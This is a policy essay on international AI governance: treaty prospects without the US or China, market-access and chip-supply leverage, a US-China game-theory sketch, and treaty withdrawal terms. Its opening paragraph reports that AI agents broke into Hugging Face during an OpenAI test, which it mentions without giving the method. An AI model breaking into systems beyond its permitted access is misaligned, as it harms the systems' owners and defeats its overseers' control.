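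The opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026 showed the gap between the states that want rules and those that hold the technology. That summer, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test. On 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI, as Aguirre recounts. Neither Finland nor Norway is home to a leading AI developer.

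President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the next day. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. American companies were asking for more coordination than their government would accept.

The Trump administration preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, a set of commitments not backed by a treaty. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord covers far more of the world's AI capability than a treaty among the 22 countries could, but it binds nobody and includes no Chinese developer.

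Chinese officials have been more supportive of international rules. At a British summit in 2023, China joined the United States and more than twenty other countries in acknowledging the risks of advanced AI, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The state planning agency promised that month to speed up AI legislation. None of these statements commits China to a limit on its own models, and China gives up little by praising an agreement that Washington has already refused.

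Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argued that rapid progress might become politically possible only after a crisis. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious enough to produce speeches and a declaration, but it did not change the American position on international governance.

### Pressure from outside

Supporters of a treaty without the United States or China have suggested several ways to influence the two from outside.

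Stigma has affected companies more than governments, as when pension funds sold their shares in makers of nuclear weapons. It might also work on AI researchers, who are few and can change jobs. But a company can train a model in a data centre without outsiders knowing what kind of model it is, whereas landmines leave evidence in the ground.

Denying market access is a more concrete threat. Aguirre wants every country to shut out AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Downs and colleagues describe a precedent in the rules on oil pollution from ships. From 1954 to 1978, treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. A new agreement in 1978 required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Ports could detain or turn away a tanker without the right certificate, and one day's detention cost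 the operator about $20,000, much more than a typical fine. Nearly all owners installed the tanks.

The tanker rules worked because an inspector could see the tanks and a tanker is useless if it cannot enter a port. AI training is hard to inspect, since a foreign regulator would need proof of how a company had trained its model. Control over market access also gives regulators only partial leverage over AI. A company that wants European customers has a strong reason to accept European audits, and foreign revenue helps pay for its next model. But the company could sell a weaker system and keep its most dangerous one for internal use, and a military project does not need foreign customers.

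**Control of chip supply** would affect AI development itself. Advanced chips depend on several firms outside the United States and mainland China. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the leading chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory. Together, the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could slow every large AI developer in the world.

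They are unlikely to use that power against the United States, on which all three rely for defence. So far, limits on chip exports have mostly served American efforts to hold China back. If a treaty relied on the same controls, China could reasonably suspect it had the same purpose and would have more reason to build its own supply. Cutting off supply also would not affect the chips that developers already own. The existing system for coordinating export controls is weak too. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on arms and sensitive technology, works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to its lists.

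Offering benefits may attract more members than making threats. Wasil and colleagues note that the agencies responsible for nuclear energy and chemical weapons help their members with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry. An AI treaty could similarly share medical or scientific systems. Sharing them would probably bring in many poorer countries, which fits what Bernauer and colleagues found about assistance, but it would not attract the United States or China, which would be supplying the benefits.

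### A bilateral deal first

The United States and China could begin with an agreement between themselves and invite others later. Two states can watch each other and retaliate directly, and the reviews of past treaties favour small groups. There is a modest precedent from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

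Whether a deal is possible depends partly on what each government thinks it would gain by cheating. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country, though that conclusion depends on how dangerous the technology is.

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0 to a state, winning the race is worth 10, and a catastrophe costs 90. If unrestrained development has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, racing while the other state holds back is worth on average:

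10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* = 10 − 100*p*

Racing is worthwhile only if the danger, *p*, is below 10 per cent. A government that puts the danger at 2 per cent will want to cheat, so a treaty would need the strong penalties Downs and colleagues describe. A government that puts it at 20 per cent will want to comply if it believes the other side is complying too. If the rival is racing, the danger already exists, and a state that holds back may only give up its chance of the prize. Two governments that fear a catastrophe therefore need inspections more than penalties, while two that do not will need both.

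The numbers are invented, but the pattern explains why campaigners work so hard to persuade officials that the danger is real. It also shows a weakness in arguments from rational self-interest, which work only if both governments believe in the danger and each believes that the other does.

A deal between major powers can break down over a dispute that has little to do with its terms. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues report that both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could check as before. A dispute over Taiwan could disrupt an AI agreement between the United States and China in the same way.

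### Leaving an AI treaty

Before agreeing to join a treaty, governments will ask how they can leave it. Finke examined this question for a limit on training computation, assuming that the NATO countries and China had joined and a few weaker states capable of frontier AI had not.

A member could leave such an agreement because the agreement had achieved its purpose, or because the member wanted to leave whether or not it had. Finke surveyed comparable treaties and found that none specifies when its purpose has been achieved. They mainly give each state a way to withdraw.

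| Treaty | Notice required | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922), limiting warships | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | None |
| START (1991), cutting nuclear arsenals | Six months | None |
| Paris Agreement (2015), on climate | One year | United States, twice |
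| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | Twelve months | None |

A weapons ban is meant to last, so it does not need a test for when to end it. Most AI campaigns want a limit only until development is safe, so somebody has to decide when that is. Finke considers giving this decision to a council of experts, but governments might disagree with the council about which dangers count. A year without accidents would be easier to check, but it would be weak evidence about the more powerful systems that the treaty had prevented, and anyone who wanted to prolong the limit could cause an accident.

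Finke therefore recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. This gives governments a reason to join, but it also favours any state that wants the limit to lapse, because that state only has to refuse every proposal until the term runs out.

Members could also withdraw earlier, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events. Finke has in mind an outsider acquiring enough chips to match the leading members. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would be free to train larger models by the time the newcomer could start. If no capable state remained outside, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, members could then normally leave only with everyone's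 consent, although a state could still try to argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed.

Four months is long enough to respond to an outsider, but short if the withdrawing state is a leader in AI. The United States or China would already have the data centres and could prepare its training run during the notice period. The other members would have four months to persuade it to stay or get ready to race.

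A departure from a treaty on superintelligence would also harm the remaining members much more than a departure from the landmine treaty does. When Poland left the landmine treaty, the danger grew mainly for people who may one day walk over Polish minefields. Belgium's ban protects Belgian fields as well as it did before, so Belgium has no new reason to leave. Clearing the mines afterwards would be slow and expensive, but possible. If a leading AI state left a treaty on superintelligence, it would endanger every other member, and their own restraint would protect them much less. They would have a strong reason to leave too, and nobody could be sure of recalling a dangerous model once people had copied it.

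A state with few chips would matter far less if it left, so applying the same withdrawal rule to every member makes little sense. Negotiators could require longer notice from the states with the most computing power and keep inspectors at their declared sites until the notice expires. They could also borrow the landmine treaty's rule that a state at war remains bound until the conflict ends, but a government that thought AI would decide the war would be the least likely to obey it.
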